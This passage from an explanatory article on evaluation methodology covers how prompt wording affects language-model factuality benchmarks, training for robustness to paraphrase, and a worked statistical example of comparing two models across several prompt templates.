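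Developers may train on a test prompt without meaning to. "Tell me a bio of" has been public since 2023, and copies of the benchmark could end up in training data. Mizrahi and colleagues found that, in 72.5% of cases, four OpenAI models did better on a benchmark's original instructions than on their estimated average over paraphrases. This might reflect exposure during training, but the original instructions may simply have been clearer than the paraphrases, which GPT-3.5 wrote.

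### Training models to handle new wordings

Developers can also train a model on many wordings so that no single one matters much. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, compared several ways to do this on four models. Sadrieh was responding to earlier findings that models trained to follow instructions still do worse on valid wordings they have not seen.

When a model is trained on several wordings of the same example, each wording implies its own small adjustment to the model's parameters, and these adjustments can conflict. Sadrieh found that for 57% of the trained parameters, at least two wordings implied changes in opposite directions, so averaging the adjustments reduced their size by about a fifth. When training updated all of a model's parameters, resolving these conflicts before combining the adjustments nearly halved the variation between wordings on individual examples,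 with little loss of accuracy.

Other methods penalize a model during training when its outputs or internal representations differ between wordings. Their gains did not carry over to test data that differed from the training data. A model can therefore look consistent on data like its training data and still be sensitive to wording on other data, so a developer's own consistency figures do not replace a test with new templates.

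On average, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from how particular wordings interacted with particular examples, and no single wording was reliably best. In a biography test, the examples are people, and these interactions average out over many names. They are therefore less likely to distort a ranking of models than a wording that helps one model with nearly everyone.

In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) trained three small models to restate a multiple-choice question and check that the answer stayed the same. The study's consistency score converts to an average standard deviation in accuracy across three wordings of a question. The table shows that consistency and accuracy did not always improve together.

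| Model and questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Deviation before | Deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 78.1% | 79.8% | 22.0 points | 16.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 73.8% | 68.5% | 26.4 points | 20.1 points |
| Mistral-7B, general knowledge | 69.7% | 73.5% | 15.8 points | 13.8 points |
| Mistral-7B, maths | 34.4% | 40.5% | 15.1 points | 16.3 points |

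Llama's improvement in consistency is probably overstated. Choi selected the questions because Llama-3.1-8B answered them inconsistently, so almost any change to that model would make it seem more consistent on them. The test questions were new, but the same two models paraphrased both the training and the test questions, so the test does not show how the trained models would handle a different style of rewording.

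Even if training made one model perfectly consistent across templates, its comparison with another model could still change with the template. If each model's interaction with the template has a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between the two interactions has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Removing model A's interaction would lower this only to 1 point, because model B's score would still depend on the template.

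### A comparison over five templates

Suppose two models write biographies of the same people under five equivalent templates, with these invented FActScores:

| Template | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 81 | +1 |
| 2 | 84 | 80 | +4 |
| 3 | 80 | 82 | −2 |
| 4 | 83 | 79 | +4 |
| 5 | 81 | 83 | −2 |
| Average | 82 | 81 | +1 |

An evaluator who used only template 2 would report that A leads by four points, and one who used only template 3 would report that B leads by two. If the test covered enough people, both results would be statistically significant.

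The standard deviation of the five differences is 3 points, so the standard error of A's average lead is 3/√5, or 1.34 points. With only five templates, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the average, from −2.7 to +4.7 points. Two equally accurate models would produce a lead at least this large, relative to its standard error, about half the time, so the data don't justify ranking either model above the other.

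A's wins on three of the five templates don't show that it is the better model, since one model always wins at least three when there are no ties. Even winning all five would be only moderate evidence, because one of two evenly matched models would do so in one test out of 16.

Calculating the standard error from the difference between the models' scores on each template accounts for how those scores vary together. Each model's scores have a standard deviation of 1.58 across templates, so treating the two columns as unrelated would give a standard error of 1.0. That is too small here because B tends to score low on the templates where A scores high. More often, some templates are harder for both models, and taking differences cancels the shared effect and makes the comparison more precise.

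If the lead stayed at 1 point and the standard deviation at 3, the evaluator would need 38 templates for the interval to exclude zero. If the test is small, adding people might help more than adding templates. Suppose the variances are the invented ones from the earlier worked design, with one reply per prompt. In a test of 25 people, chance differences between replies and between person-template combinations would contribute 8 of the 9 units of variance. With 500 people they would contribute only 0.4, and almost all the rest would be real interaction, which only more templates can average out.

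The standard error of 1.34 points applies only to the people in the test. To generalise to other people, the evaluator can calculate A's lead for every person under every template and use the earlier formula for the standard error of the mean. Suppose the lead, averaged over templates, varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 500 people, the choice of people contributes a standard error of 15/√500, or 0.67 points. Combining this with the 1.34 points from the choice of templates gives √(0.67² + 1.34²), or about 1.5 points.

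Small leads between current models also need to be tested across several templates. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini differed by 0.7 points in OpenAI's 2025 results. If that lead varied between templates with a standard deviation of just 1 point, establishing it would take 11 templates.

This suggests that an evaluator should call one model more factual than another at writing biographies only if the 95% interval for its average lead lies entirely above zero. Both models must write about the same people from the same set of equivalent templates, and the same scorer must grade them. Neither model should have trained on these templates, and since developers rarely publish their training data, newly written templates are the safest choice. The lead should also remain when abstentions are scored as zero.

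An interval that includes zero does not show that the models are equal. In the example, A could be more than four points better. To call two models equally factual, the evaluator should choose a margin in advance, such as one point, and show that the whole interval lies within it. If a study used a single template, its claim should name that template.
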